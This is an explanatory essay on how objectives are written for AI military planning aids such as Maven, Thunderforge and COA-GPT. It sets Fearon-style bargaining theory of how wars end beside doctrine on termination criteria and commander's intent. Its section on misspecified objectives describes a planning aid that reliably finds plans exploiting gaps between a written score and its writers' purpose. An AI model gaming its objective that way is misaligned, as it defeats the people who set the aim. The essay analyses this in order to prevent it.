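# Specifying war termination objectives for AI military planning aids

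## AI planning aids and how they are given an objective

A planning aid is software that drafts, compares or ranks military plans for human decision-makers. Simulations and rule-based programs have helped with parts of this work for decades. More recently, developers have built planning aids on large language models, which are programs that generate text in response to written instructions. A candidate plan for a mission is called a course of action, and a headquarters normally prepares several before its commander picks one. To produce or rank courses of action, a planning aid needs an objective, which is whatever people tell it to achieve. They can give it the objective as text, a list of goals or a score.

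War termination is the process by which fighting stops and the parties settle terms. Political leaders usually want it to come soon, so "end the conflict quickly" is a natural instruction to put at the top of a plan, but it is hard to write well. Days of fighting are easy to count, but whether an enemy government accepts terms and later keeps them depends on people whom no planner controls. Software that searches for the plan with the best predicted result ranks plans only by what the objective contains, so a result left out of the objective does not affect the ranking, even if the people who wrote the objective cared about it.

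### What planning aids do in a headquarters

Military staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information that bears on a decision (Richards and Arrington, *The Machine Staff*, 2026). Each staff officer follows part of it (intelligence, the state of friendly forces, terrain, supply) and turns it into a judgement the commander can use. In planning, they work out what the mission requires, develop several courses of action, test them against likely enemy responses in a wargame and compare the results. Planning aids now do some of the work at each of these steps.

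In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base that Richards and Arrington describe, an AI system built courses of action in less than a minute and earned a viability rating of 97 percent. Human planners took roughly 19 minutes and earned 48 percent. A plan counted as viable if it could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces, so a viable plan could still serve no useful purpose. The trial lasted only two weeks, and the vendor had cleaned and translated the data before its software received the problem. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

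The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, was in use in every US combatant command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). It is primarily a targeting system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how it works. Computer-vision models mark possible targets on a shared map, and the user selects one. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects on the same screen. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

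Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes Maven as "coming up with a course of action". In DefenseScoop's (2026) account of his presentation, this means only different ways to attack a target that someone has already identified. Language models have widened the system's functions. According to a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS, they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has supplied these functions, but in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court. The same instruction may therefore go to a different model in the future.

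Thunderforge is intended for higher levels of command. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025, with Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as the first recipients. Defense One (2025) lists the intended uses as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". The contract announcement, which MeriTalk quotes, describes plans for software agents to run simulated wargames and refine proposed courses of action. Choosing the best aircraft for a strike takes the purpose of the war as given, but developing a campaign for a whole theatre requires someone to write down what would count as the war's end.

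People still make the formal decisions. Agent Network, a Pentagon project launched in June 2026, scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department of War says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the system does not select or strike targets on its own, and promises that commanders remain in charge of every decision. People also write the planning aid's objective, or approve one that a contractor has written. The aid influences decisions by determining which options reach the commander and in what order. A commander may choose freely among three courses of action, but the aid will have presented those three because they scored well on its objective.

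### Prompts, scores and lists

The Pentagon publishes little about how users phrase objectives for Maven or Thunderforge. More is public about research prototypes, which take objectives as prompt text, a scoring function, or a structured list of goals and constraints.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planning aid from the US Army Research Laboratory that is given its objective in a prompt, the written input to a language model. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, first receives standing instructions to assist a commander, give every friendly unit exactly one command, and draw on excerpts of doctrine about forms of attack and defence. The user then supplies the mission, the terrain and a list of forces. In the test scenario, run in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*, the mission was to move friendly forces east across a river by several bridges, destroy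 all hostile forces and finally seize a position called OBJ Lion East. The model returned named plans with a short summary and a command for each unit. A person could comment in ordinary language, receive a revised plan and approve it.

Those comments are also part of the objective. In the tests, the first comment was an instruction to have both friendly aviation units engage the enemy aviation unit directly. Goecks and Waytowich interpret this as a commander's wish to prioritize control of the air, which was not in the original mission text. The standing instructions also required each plan to be "acceptable", meaning that it balanced cost and risk against the advantage gained, but they didn't specify how much cost or risk a given advantage would justify. When an objective is written in prose, the model fills such gaps itself, and a reader cannot tell from the prompt how it will fill them.

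A scoring function, a rule that turns a plan's predicted results into a number used to rank plans, makes trade-offs between goals explicit. Military staffs worked with such rules on paper long before they had language models. Appendix F of JP 5-0, the US armed forces' manual for joint planning, contains a numerical table for comparing courses of action. Officers list the criteria that matter, give each a weight for its importance, score every course of action against every criterion, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. Suppose that one course of action scores 3 for speed and 1 for safety, and another scores 1 for speed and 3 for safety. If speed counts double, the first wins by 7 to 5. If safety counts double instead, the second wins by the same margin, although both plans are unchanged.

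The number for importance is a weight: how much one result counts against another in a scoring function, so that enough of one can buy the other. A limit is a condition that a plan must meet whatever its score. Three lines are enough to show both:

- Subtract 1 point for every day of fighting.
- Subtract 10 points for every power station destroyed.
- Reject any plan that cuts off the city's water.

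The numbers in the first two lines are weights, and the third line is a limit. A plan that takes 30 days and destroys two power stations scores −50. A plan that takes 60 days and destroys none scores −60, so the faster plan wins because the 30 days it saves outweigh the loss of two power stations. A plan that ends the fighting in 10 days by cutting off the water would score −10, the best of the three, but the limit rules it out. If the author had instead made cutting off the water a 20-point penalty, that plan would have won with −30.

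COA-GPT has a scoring function as well as a prompt. Once a person had approved a plan, the researchers ran it repeatedly in the game and scored what happened:

score = 10 × (friendly units that advance over a bridge) + 10 × (enemy units neutralised) − 10 × (retreats over a bridge already crossed) − 10 × (friendly units lost)

All four weights are equal in size, so destroying one enemy unit exactly offsets losing one friendly unit. The friendly side had 16 units and the enemy 17. Two plans could each bring all 16 friendly units across the river, with one destroying the whole enemy force and losing ten units, and the other destroying nine enemy units and losing two. Both would score 230. Few commanders would consider the plans equal, and commanders would disagree about which was better.

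The four terms also give no points for seizing OBJ Lion East, the position that the mission text named as the final aim. In this scenario the omission may do little harm, because a force that has crossed the river and destroyed the defenders can usually drive on to its destination. But the researchers judged the plan by a different objective from the one in the text the model planned from, and the model's instructions did not include the score.

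The results show why the choice of terms matters. Across 50 simulated runs for each version of the system, COA-GPT's plans scored higher on average than those of earlier AI methods, and the best version, after human comments, came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's score. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods did and destroyed roughly as many enemy units, so its advantage must have come from the two terms about bridges. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the losses to COA-GPT giving each unit a single order at the start, whereas the other methods could adjust throughout the battle, which seems a fair explanation. Whether the plans were better, and not only higher-scoring, depends on whether ten points is the right penalty for a lost unit.

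A structured list of goals and constraints is more formal than prose but less formal than a formula. In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023) aimed to produce such lists automatically from written text. They based the approach on commander's intent, the short statement of an operation's purpose and end state that subordinates follow when the plan no longer fits. They used the board game *Risk*, in which players fight for territory on a map. Participants placed their troops, rated six goals from −100 to 100, chose up to eight constraints and then described their strategy in a paragraph. For the goal of maximising battles, a rating of 100 meant fighting as often as possible and −100 as rarely as possible. A typical constraint limited the number of continents on which the player could have troops. A planner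 could use the ratings as weights and the constraints as limits, though the researchers did not connect one to the interface.

They trained a small language model on 1,053 such examples to recover the list from the paragraph and the troop placements. They then compared it on 30 unseen cases with human readers and the version of ChatGPT available at the time.

| Reader | Goals correct, of 6 | Constraints correct, of 8 |
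|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| Human readers | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The model beat both but still got fewer than half of the goals right. Some of the errors may be near misses, since the researchers sorted the ratings into five bands and a rating just over a boundary counts as wrong. Tambwekar and colleagues suspect that participants did not share a common scale, so that one person's 60 was another's 90. The human readers were recruits from an online panel, not staff officers, and newer language models would probably do better than the ChatGPT of that period. But the task was easier than real staff work in one respect, because participants filled in the list before they wrote the paragraph and their prose tended to echo its wording. All three readers were better at recovering constraints, such as "no troops on Blue", than goals, such as how much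 the writer cared about avoiding battle.

### Misspecified objectives

An objective is misspecified if a plan can satisfy it while defeating its writers' purpose. COA-GPT's score is a mild example, because a force could cross every bridge, destroy every enemy unit and halt a mile short of the position it was sent to take without losing points. Whoever writes an objective seldom notices such a gap, because everyone involved knows what the operation is for and mentally supplies the missing term.

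Two other failures can lead to an equally bad plan. One is a wrong forecast, in which the objective is sound but the plan does not produce the predicted result. A clear example comes from *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese system that generates air-attack plans and tests them in simulation. A language model ranked seven plans on paper and placed one of them fourth. In the simulation, the defenders predicted that plan's route and positioned their fire to meet it. The attackers suffered severe losses, and the plan dropped to sixth. The objective was the same before and after the test, but the estimate of what the plan would achieve was wrong.

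A model can also fail to follow clear instructions. In the *Risk* study, ChatGPT sometimes returned more constraints than the rules allowed or used kinds of constraint that were not on the list, and the researchers had to point out the mistake.

One can tell these failures apart by examining the outcome the planning aid predicted. If that outcome meets the objective as written but would dismay the people who wrote it, they misspecified the objective. If it would have pleased them but events took another course, the forecast was wrong. If it does not meet the objective as written, the model did not follow its instructions. A bad plan can involve more than one of these failures.

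Wrong forecasts, violated instructions and misspecified objectives need different remedies. A more accurate simulator reduces wrong forecasts, and better instruction-following reduces violations. Neither corrects a misspecified objective, and both can make its effects worse, because a planning aid that predicts well and follows instructions closely will more reliably find a plan that exploits the gap between the written objective and the purpose of the operation. Human review helps if the reviewer compares the plan with that purpose and not only with the written objective.

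### What recent planning systems optimise

IFPV is one of the more complete systems in the open literature, and its objective is unusually easy to inspect. One language-model agent searches for routes, another estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time, and a third assembles a timed plan for bombers and fighters. A rule-based checker then rejects plans that break limits on resources, timing or the logic of the actions, and sends them back for repair. The surviving plans go into a simulator against an opponent that predicts the attackers' movements. Huang and colleagues rank the results by a Plan Quality Score:

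PQS = λ₁ × (success rate) − λ₂ × (cost) − λ₃ × (deviation from the planned route)

The three λs are weights. Cost is a weighted combination of aircraft losses and ammunition used. Success means the attackers destroyed the opponent's core target, a command centre. Against a fixed, simpler opponent, the full system succeeded in 86 percent of runs, compared with 72 percent for a single language model that wrote the plan in one step. The full system also lost fewer aircraft.

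Its plans took about 12 simulated seconds to destroy the target, slightly longer than the single model's 11. Huang and colleagues argue that a reliable plan is better than a fast but fragile one. That is a sensible judgement, and their score is consistent with it because it has no term for time. An objective built around speed would have favoured the faster plans.

IFPV does not represent how a war ends. A run stops when the command centre is destroyed, when all the attacking units are destroyed, or after 20 simulated seconds. The opponent moves and shoots but cannot surrender, negotiate or retaliate somewhere else, and the simulation has no civilians. This is a reasonable simplification for a system that plans a single air raid. It would become a problem if a developer scored a campaign the same way, replacing "command centre destroyed" with "war won".

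*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) comes closer to the question but does not pursue it. The paper proposes a design rather than reporting on a working system, and two of its three authors work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. A language model would read the operation order from higher headquarters and extract the task, purpose, constraints and end state, meaning the conditions that should hold when the military's objectives have been achieved. AI wargames would then test friendly courses of action against the enemy's most likely one. The system would show commanders the estimated probability of success, expected damage and reliability of each, and recommend the one most likely to succeed.

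The meaning of "succeed" thus depends on what the language model extracts from the order, and Park and colleagues say that this step demands more precision than any other. They give "Enemy neutralized within the operational area" as a sample end state and a river as a sample constraint. They leave strategy out of the design because it involves diplomacy and politics as well as military factors. This is defensible for a tool that serves a battalion or a corps, but it also means that the planning aid would take its definition of success from an order written at a higher level, and would have no way to register that an enemy neutralised in one area had decided to fight on in another.

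## What has to happen for a war to end

Unless an army completely destroys the enemy's ability to fight, it cannot end a war until someone on the other side also decides to stop. *Bargaining and War* (Wagner, 2000) argues that nearly all wars end when states that could go on fighting agree not to. The historian Hew Strachan (2026), in *How do wars end?*, extends this point to wars that end in unconditional surrender, since even those involve some negotiation. The losing side has to conclude that more fighting will not achieve what it hoped for, and the winning side has to conclude that it will gain more from a settlement than from fighting on.

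The rare exception is what lawyers call debellatio, in which one state occupies all of another and no meaningful army or government remains to accept anything.

Outsiders cannot choose the end of a war either. Before his re-election, Donald Trump claimed more than 50 times that he could end the war in Ukraine within 24 hours. From March to May 2025, the United States tried to broker a peace. According to Strachan, Russia wanted to move straight to a settlement on its own terms, Ukraine wanted a ceasefire first, and the two could not even agree on which should come first.

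### Ceasefire, armistice, surrender and peace treaty

The order mattered because a ceasefire and a settlement do different things. A ceasefire suspends the fighting, everywhere or in one place, but the armed conflict legally continues. Military commanders can agree to one themselves. Unless the agreement forbids it, each side may use the pause to bring up reinforcements and supplies, build fortifications, gather intelligence and otherwise prepare to fight again, according to the *Ukraine Symposium* (2022) from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war. Small omissions in the text can have serious consequences. The 1991 ceasefire with Iraq grounded its fixed-wing aircraft but allowed helicopters, which Iraq then used against the Kurds and the Marsh Arabs.

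Since the Second World War, many lawyers have used "armistice" to mean an agreement that ends the armed conflict without restoring normal relations. In this sense, governments have to conclude it, and a breach does not revive the right to fight. The Korean armistice of 1953 is the standard example, though lawyers dispute whether it fits. The US Defense Department's law of war manual treats an armistice as a suspension of fighting, and Levie holds in *Armistice* that the state of war continues after it. Anyone who puts "armistice" in an objective therefore needs to specify which meaning they intend.

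Surrender means that one side gives up the fight. In an unconditional surrender, such as Germany's or Japan's in 1945, that side does so without securing terms first. A peace treaty restores ordinary relations between the states and may settle borders or reparations. It can come long after the fighting ends. Germany and the wartime Allies did not sign a treaty that did this until 1990. A treaty that an aggressor extracts by unlawful force is void, so a state that started a war illegally cannot secure its gains by making the victim sign. Many recent wars have ended without a treaty. *From Treaties to Tweets* (2024) argues that this informality encourages long, low-level conflicts that are neither war nor peace.

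Lawyers also disagree about when a side may resume fighting under a ceasefire that has no end date. Some say it may do so at will after giving notice, and others say it may do so only in self-defence. Peter Konchak, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Ceasefire in International Armed Conflict* (2024) that each side must hold its fire until the other seriously violates the agreement, but that the violation need not be an attack. In 1993 and 1998, for example, members of the US-led coalition used force against Iraq partly because Iraq had failed to meet its disarmament obligations.

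A ceasefire can thus satisfy an instruction to stop the fighting even though the war has not ended. The American Red Cross' *Ceasefires and IHL* (2025) records that the United States, Israel and Iran entered a ceasefire on 23 June 2025. In 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A planning aid whose objective was to stop the fighting by the end of June 2025 would have counted that ceasefire as a complete success.

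### The bargaining range

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of why states fail to settle. Fearon reasoned that both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have done better to agree at the start on whatever division the war produces. A good explanation of a war has to identify what prevented that agreement.

His model has two sides, A and B, and a prize worth 1, such as a territory. A settlement gives A some share of the prize and B the rest. If they fight to the finish, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, in the same units as the prize.

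- What A expects from fighting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a
- What B expects from fighting: 1 − p − b

A prefers any share above p − a to further fighting. B keeps whatever A does not get, so B prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + b. The bargaining range, which is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to further fighting, therefore runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, the total the two sides would lose by fighting, so an acceptable deal exists whenever fighting would cause a combined loss.

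Suppose p = 0.6, a = 0.1 and b = 0.15. A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.25, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 to fighting. If they settle at 0.6, B keeps 0.4, and compared with fighting, A gains 0.1 and B gains 0.15.

The costs are relative to the value of the prize, so the same casualties make b small for a government that believes its survival is at stake and large for one fighting over a distant island. The result also requires that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thought both conditions usually hold. Some prizes look indivisible, such as the Spanish throne, the dispute over which helped to start the Franco-Prussian War, but states can usually add money or concessions on another issue to the deal. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

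Fearon's basic model treats war as a single gamble that runs to the end. Wagner corrected this by letting the sides settle at any point, which makes fighting part of the bargaining. In a war already under way, p is A's chance of winning from now on, and a and b are the losses still to come. Past losses are the same whether or not the sides settle, so they do not affect the calculation.

Hurting the enemy more raises b, but that won't necessarily end the war. If b rises from 0.15 to 0.25, the top of the range moves from 0.75 to 0.85 and A can hope for better terms, but the deals between 0.5 and 0.75 were already available. Lake and Wan (2025) make the general point in *Paradigm Shift* that power affects who gains more from a settlement, not how likely the war is. If two sides keep fighting although a range exists, something is stopping them from finding a deal in it or from trusting one.

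### When the sides disagree about who is winning

The two sides may fail to reach a deal because they estimate p differently. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A insists on at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, but B will give up at most 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. No deal satisfies both, although the costs of fighting have not changed. In general, the range disappears when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than a + b. Here the difference is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.25.

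Suppose a month of combat goes worse for A than A expected but better than B expected. A lowers its estimate to 0.65, and B raises its estimate to 0.45.

| | A's estimate of p | B's estimate of p | Least A accepts | Most B gives | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared estimate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Before the month of combat | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 | none |
| After it | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.6 |

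The sides still disagree, but by less than the fighting would cost them, so a settlement is possible. Higher costs could also have opened a range of settlements acceptable to both sides. With b at 0.25 and the original estimates, B would have offered up to 0.65. Punishing an enemy can therefore produce a settlement when the disagreement is modest, as long as the punishment does not harden its view of what is at stake.

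Fearon argues that the two sides fight instead of simply comparing what they know because each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. His example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and refused any real compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, and Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Japan could not use that knowledge in the negotiations because Russia had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing its war plan would have ruined the plan.

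Combat is harder to fake than a diplomatic note. Goemans, a political scientist who studies how wars end, and a co-author applied this idea to Ukraine. According to the University of Rochester's summary of their article, they argue that people focus too much on what politicians say and too little on observed behaviour and the battlefield.

The learning can be slow, and the sides may not exchange offers steadily while it happens. B knows things about its own strength that bear on what a deal is worth to A, much as the seller of a used car knows things that bear on what the car is worth to a buyer. If B eagerly accepted A's offer, A would infer that B was weaker than it had seemed and regret not asking for more. Fearon (2021) shows that when the sides cannot commit to deals they would regret in this way, they can fight for long stretches without making a serious offer. He considers this typical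 of both interstate and civil wars. The absence of talks is therefore weak evidence that the sides are no closer to a settlement.

### When a deal would not hold

The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. This problem remains even if both sides know everything. The usual cause is a coming shift in power.

In the first example, p = 0.6, a = 0.1 and b = 0.15, and both sides agree on all three values. Suppose A would use a short ceasefire to rebuild its forces, raising its chance of winning to 0.9. It could then reopen the terms and would accept no less than 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, leaving B with at most 0.2. B expects 1 − 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.25 from fighting now, before A rebuilds, so B fights. Both sides would have done better with a lasting split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A would promise to keep to that split, but B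 knows that A will have good reason to break the promise once it has rearmed.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) derives the general condition that bargaining breaks down if power shifts from one period to the next by more than the sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the shift of 0.3 exceeds the saving of 0.25. Fearon adds that even if B does not fear an attack, it fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once A had grown stronger.

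More combat helps solve this problem only if it changes what A will be able to do later, for instance by destroying the forces that A would have rebuilt. Revealing information doesn't help, because neither side is mistaken about anything. *How Wars End* (Reiter, 2010) uses this reasoning to explain why some states pursue total victory despite mounting losses. If they annex or occupy the enemy's territory, or replace its government, the enemy cannot break the agreement.

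The Allies' demand for Germany's unconditional surrender, announced in January 1943, is a common example. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* attributes it largely to their belief that no deal with Hitler would be enforceable. Strachan adds that Roosevelt and Churchill wanted to reassure Stalin, who was pressing them to open a second front. The two explanations are compatible, but Strachan's shows that governments can choose a war aim to support an alliance as well as to fit their theory of how the war will end.

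The terms of a settlement can themselves cause the shift in power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some small Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Some remedies are less drastic than total victory. A rising power may limit its own strength, or give the other side compensating gains, to avoid being attacked. European states gave each other such gains in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries when one of them acquired territory. An outside power can guarantee the agreement, or the sides can carry it out in small steps so that no single step changes the balance of power much. Any of these remedies has to be written into the terms, and a plan that stops when the enemy agrees to talk includes none of them.

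### Leaders who lose more than the war

The model treats each side as a single decision-maker, but the people who decide whether to accept terms may have much more at stake personally than their country does. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, collected data on how leaders lost office and what happened to them next. About 8 percent of those who left in the regular way, for instance through an election, suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those removed irregularly, typically by a coup. He also found that international conflict barely affected the risk of regular removal but significantly affected the risk of irregular removal.

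Suppose a settlement would leave a losing country with 30 percent of the prize, while fighting on offers a one in ten chance of winning everything. The country should settle. But if its leader expects prison or death after either a partial or a total loss, fighting on is the better choice for him. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans argues that the temptation is strongest in mixed regimes, where several groups compete for power but much of the population has no access to it. He thinks democracies and full autocracies are more willing to withdraw from a war they are not winning. He uses the argument to explain why German and Russian leaders continued the First World War after realising they were losing.

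Civil wars may follow a similar pattern. Prorok (2013) argues that when a side is losing, a leader whose followers hold him or her responsible for starting the war has more reason to prolong it than a successor who can blame someone else.

However, defeat does not always bring a leader down. The Cato Institute's *Why Putin May Endure* points to Gamal Abdel Nasser, who lost disastrously to Israel in 1967 and was still president of Egypt when he died three years later. A leader's choice depends on the punishment he expects, which may differ from the historical average.

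### Objections to the bargaining model

Lake and Wan report that the bargaining account has displaced older theories in widely used textbooks. They say its major challenge is whether decision-makers are rational. Fearon himself supplied some evidence for doubting that they are. If leaders reasoned rationally about relative strength, the records of past crises should show them concluding that an opponent who refuses to back down must be stronger than they had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear instance. Leaders often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, but not of its ability to win.

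Some theorists have responded by modeling people as imperfect reasoners. Others, such as Goemans, assume that the leader is rational rather than the state. Neither approach solves the practical problem that a defeat may not change the enemy's estimate of p, even if it would change a careful observer's.

Long wars are also hard to explain. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell doubts that the fighters were still learning about each other after so long, and he attributes wars that outlast any plausible uncertainty to commitment problems. But a commitment problem should prevent a negotiated peace, and Fearon notes that long conflicts often end in one. Most likely, uncertainty and commitment problems both operate in many wars, and something changes before the end, as when the balance of power shifts or a guarantor arrives.

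Learning more about an opponent's aims can also make peace less likely. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made a series of concessions. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more confident that it knew what he wanted and that it would not grant it. In Powell's view, war came because the uncertainty had been resolved. A plan that relies on combat to bring two sides to agreement assumes that a deal acceptable to both exists.

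The last objection is that the model fits almost anything. States always have secrets, and no world government ever enforces their promises, so neither fact can explain why one dispute leads to war and another does not. Fearon conceded this and replied that the explanation must come from things that vary, such as the size of a power shift or the cost of fighting. Reiter tested the account against more than twenty cases of war termination. During a war, though, nobody can measure p, a and b with much confidence, and the conclusions depend on who estimates them. Person, in *Why Ukraine Shouldn’t Negotiate with Putin*, used bargaining theory to argue that the war in Ukraine could end only with Russia's military defeat. Someone who judged the commitment problem differently could use the same theory to recommend talks.

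### What a planner has to find out

The strategist Fred Iklé observed that governments plan how to fight a war far more carefully than how to stop it. *How the Operational Level Can Help End Wars Better* (Lake, 2016), a Canadian staff-college paper by an army major, gives an example. On the eve of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks told Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, to pay attention to "the day after" while Franks paid attention to "the day of". Citing an earlier study by Bruce Bade, the paper also says that politicians leave the aim vague because they lose credibility if they announce an objective and miss it, so they tend to tell the military what to avoid. Such orders leave out three pieces of information that someone has to supply before anyone can write termination criteria, the standards for concluding an operation.

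One question is who on the other side can agree to end the war. The answer includes the people who can order the forces to stop and those who could refuse the order or overthrow whoever gave it. These groups may become ready for peace at different times. Strachan recalls that European monarchs made terms with Napoleon after losing major battles, but that from 1807 their peoples chose to fight on under French occupation. A campaign that kills the leaders who could sign a settlement makes it harder to identify who can agree to one.

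The planner also needs to know what those people would accept. A combat simulator can produce an estimate of p, but the enemy acts on its own estimate and on how heavily it weighs its losses. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, find that leaders also concede more readily when losing office is less dangerous for them. An offer of safe exile might therefore do more to end a war than another month of bombing, but a planning aid limited to military actions would not propose it.

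Whether a deal holds also depends on which side would grow stronger during a pause, which terms would limit that, and who would respond to a breach. The second Minsk agreement of 2015, which was meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine, addressed some of this by providing for a ceasefire, international monitors and a zone free of heavy weapons. But monitors can only report a violation, and in Strachan's judgement the terms satisfied neither side. Sporadic fighting continued until Russia launched its full invasion in 2022.

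## From political aim to termination criteria, end state and commander's intent

Once planners know who on the other side could end a war and what those people might accept, someone has to turn that knowledge into instructions. Armed forces have long instructed people through a sequence of steps that begins with a political aim and ends with a few sentences from the commander. Most of these steps could also supply the objective for a planning aid.

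The US version is in the 2020 edition of JP 5-0. NATO's counterpart is *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), usually called AJP-5. The current edition, which took effect in June 2026, still uses the term "termination criteria", and planners are to treat the criteria as "a fundamental element of planning".

### The steps and who approves them

Planning starts with strategic guidance, which sets out what political leaders want from the operation and what they will commit to it. In the United States this guidance comes from the President and the Secretary of Defense, and in NATO from the North Atlantic Council, on which every member state sits. According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, joint planning turns guidance from the President and the Secretary into military activities and also gives them options to consider.

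Termination criteria, the standards for concluding the operation, come next. In US practice, the President or the Secretary approves them. In NATO, the political leadership defines them, and the strategic headquarters incorporates them into its plan before sending them to the operational commander. Commanders use them to plan the withdrawal of forces and regularly review progress against them. According to NATO, a lasting settlement usually also requires both sides to accept terms, so at least one criterion will normally depend on the enemy.

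The two manuals use "end state" differently. NATO uses it for a political statement of the conditions for an acceptable conclusion. The Council will probably write this statement, and should do so well before forces are committed. JP 5-0 uses the narrower term "military end state" for the conditions that hold once the military objectives have been achieved. After that point, the President no longer needs the armed forces as the main means of achieving the remaining national aims. A prompt that uses "end state" should specify which meaning applies, because a political end state may include how a foreign government behaves for years afterwards, which no military plan can deliver.

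Military objectives are the results that forces must achieve to reach the end state. The term is narrower here than it is for a planning aid. These objectives form a hierarchy, from the strategic objectives in the Council's planning directive down to those of a single joint force. NATO advises commanders to word them as effects on the people whose behaviour matters. The South Korean design's sample end state does not follow this advice, since it mentions only neutralised enemy units.

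Doctrine also covers limits. American officers call a limit a constraint if it requires an action, such as keeping a refugee route open, and a restraint if it forbids one, such as crossing a certain river. Limits can come from international law, treaties, the operation's mandate or the conditions that individual countries attach to the use of their troops.

| Step | United States | NATO |
|---|---|---|
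| Strategic guidance | President and Secretary of Defense | North Atlantic Council |
| Termination criteria | President or Secretary of Defense | Political leadership |
| End state | Regional commander proposes it; the Secretary reviews it with the plan | Probably the Council |
| Military objectives | Regional commander, within the plan the Secretary reviews | Council for strategic ones; commanders for their own level, subject to review above |
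| Limits | Any higher authority, and the law | Any higher authority, the law and contributing countries |
| Commander's intent | The commander | The commander |

At the end of this process, NATO staffs recommend the course of action with the highest probability of success that fits the commander's attitude to risk and keeps within acceptable costs. This means maximising one quantity subject to limits, and a planning aid could take over the calculation with little change once the earlier steps had defined "success" and "acceptable".

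NATO mentions termination criteria early, among the ideas that shape an operation, but its fuller instructions for them come under writing the plan, after the commander has chosen a course of action. Human planners who have followed the politics may have a fair idea of the criteria before then. The timing could cause trouble for a planning aid, which will rank courses of action by other measures if it doesn't have the criteria.

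### Why commander's intent works between people

US joint doctrine defines commander's intent as a clear and concise expression of purpose and military end state that helps subordinates achieve the commander's desired results "without further orders". The commander writes the statement, or at least takes ownership of it, and it must fit the superior commander's intent. NATO prescribes no format but requires the statement to cover at least the purpose, whether the main activities happen at the same time or in sequence, which risks the commander accepts or refuses, and how the operation serves higher objectives.

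Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge, and the intent is to get a supply column across the river before dark. The company finds the bridge destroyed. Its captain cannot carry out the order, but the intent still applies, so he secures a ford two miles upstream. He can do this because he understands much that the intent did not state.

Some of that understanding comes from shared training. Officers who have attended the same schools and run the same exercises know what "secure" and "delay" require, and those who have served under a commander for a year know how much risk that person will tolerate. A language model trained on published doctrine can usually give the textbook meaning of a task, but it has access to the commander's habits only if someone writes them down. Replacing the model may also change how the same sentence is interpreted, whereas a replacement officer has much the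 same schooling as his predecessor.

The human part of this shared training could weaken too. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that command intuition develops through practice and experience, and that it erodes when people defer to AI instead of using their own judgement. If they are right, such deference would make officers worse at writing intent and at spotting when a planning aid has misread it.

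Unstated limits are harder to supply. A captain told to open a road by morning does not need an order forbidding him to burn down the village beside it. A language model may well reject a plan to burn the village too, because it learns many such limits from its training text and developers train it to refuse some requests. But some limits never appear in public text. A country may lend its troops to an operation on condition that they stay south of a certain line, and a model cannot take that condition into account unless someone supplies it.

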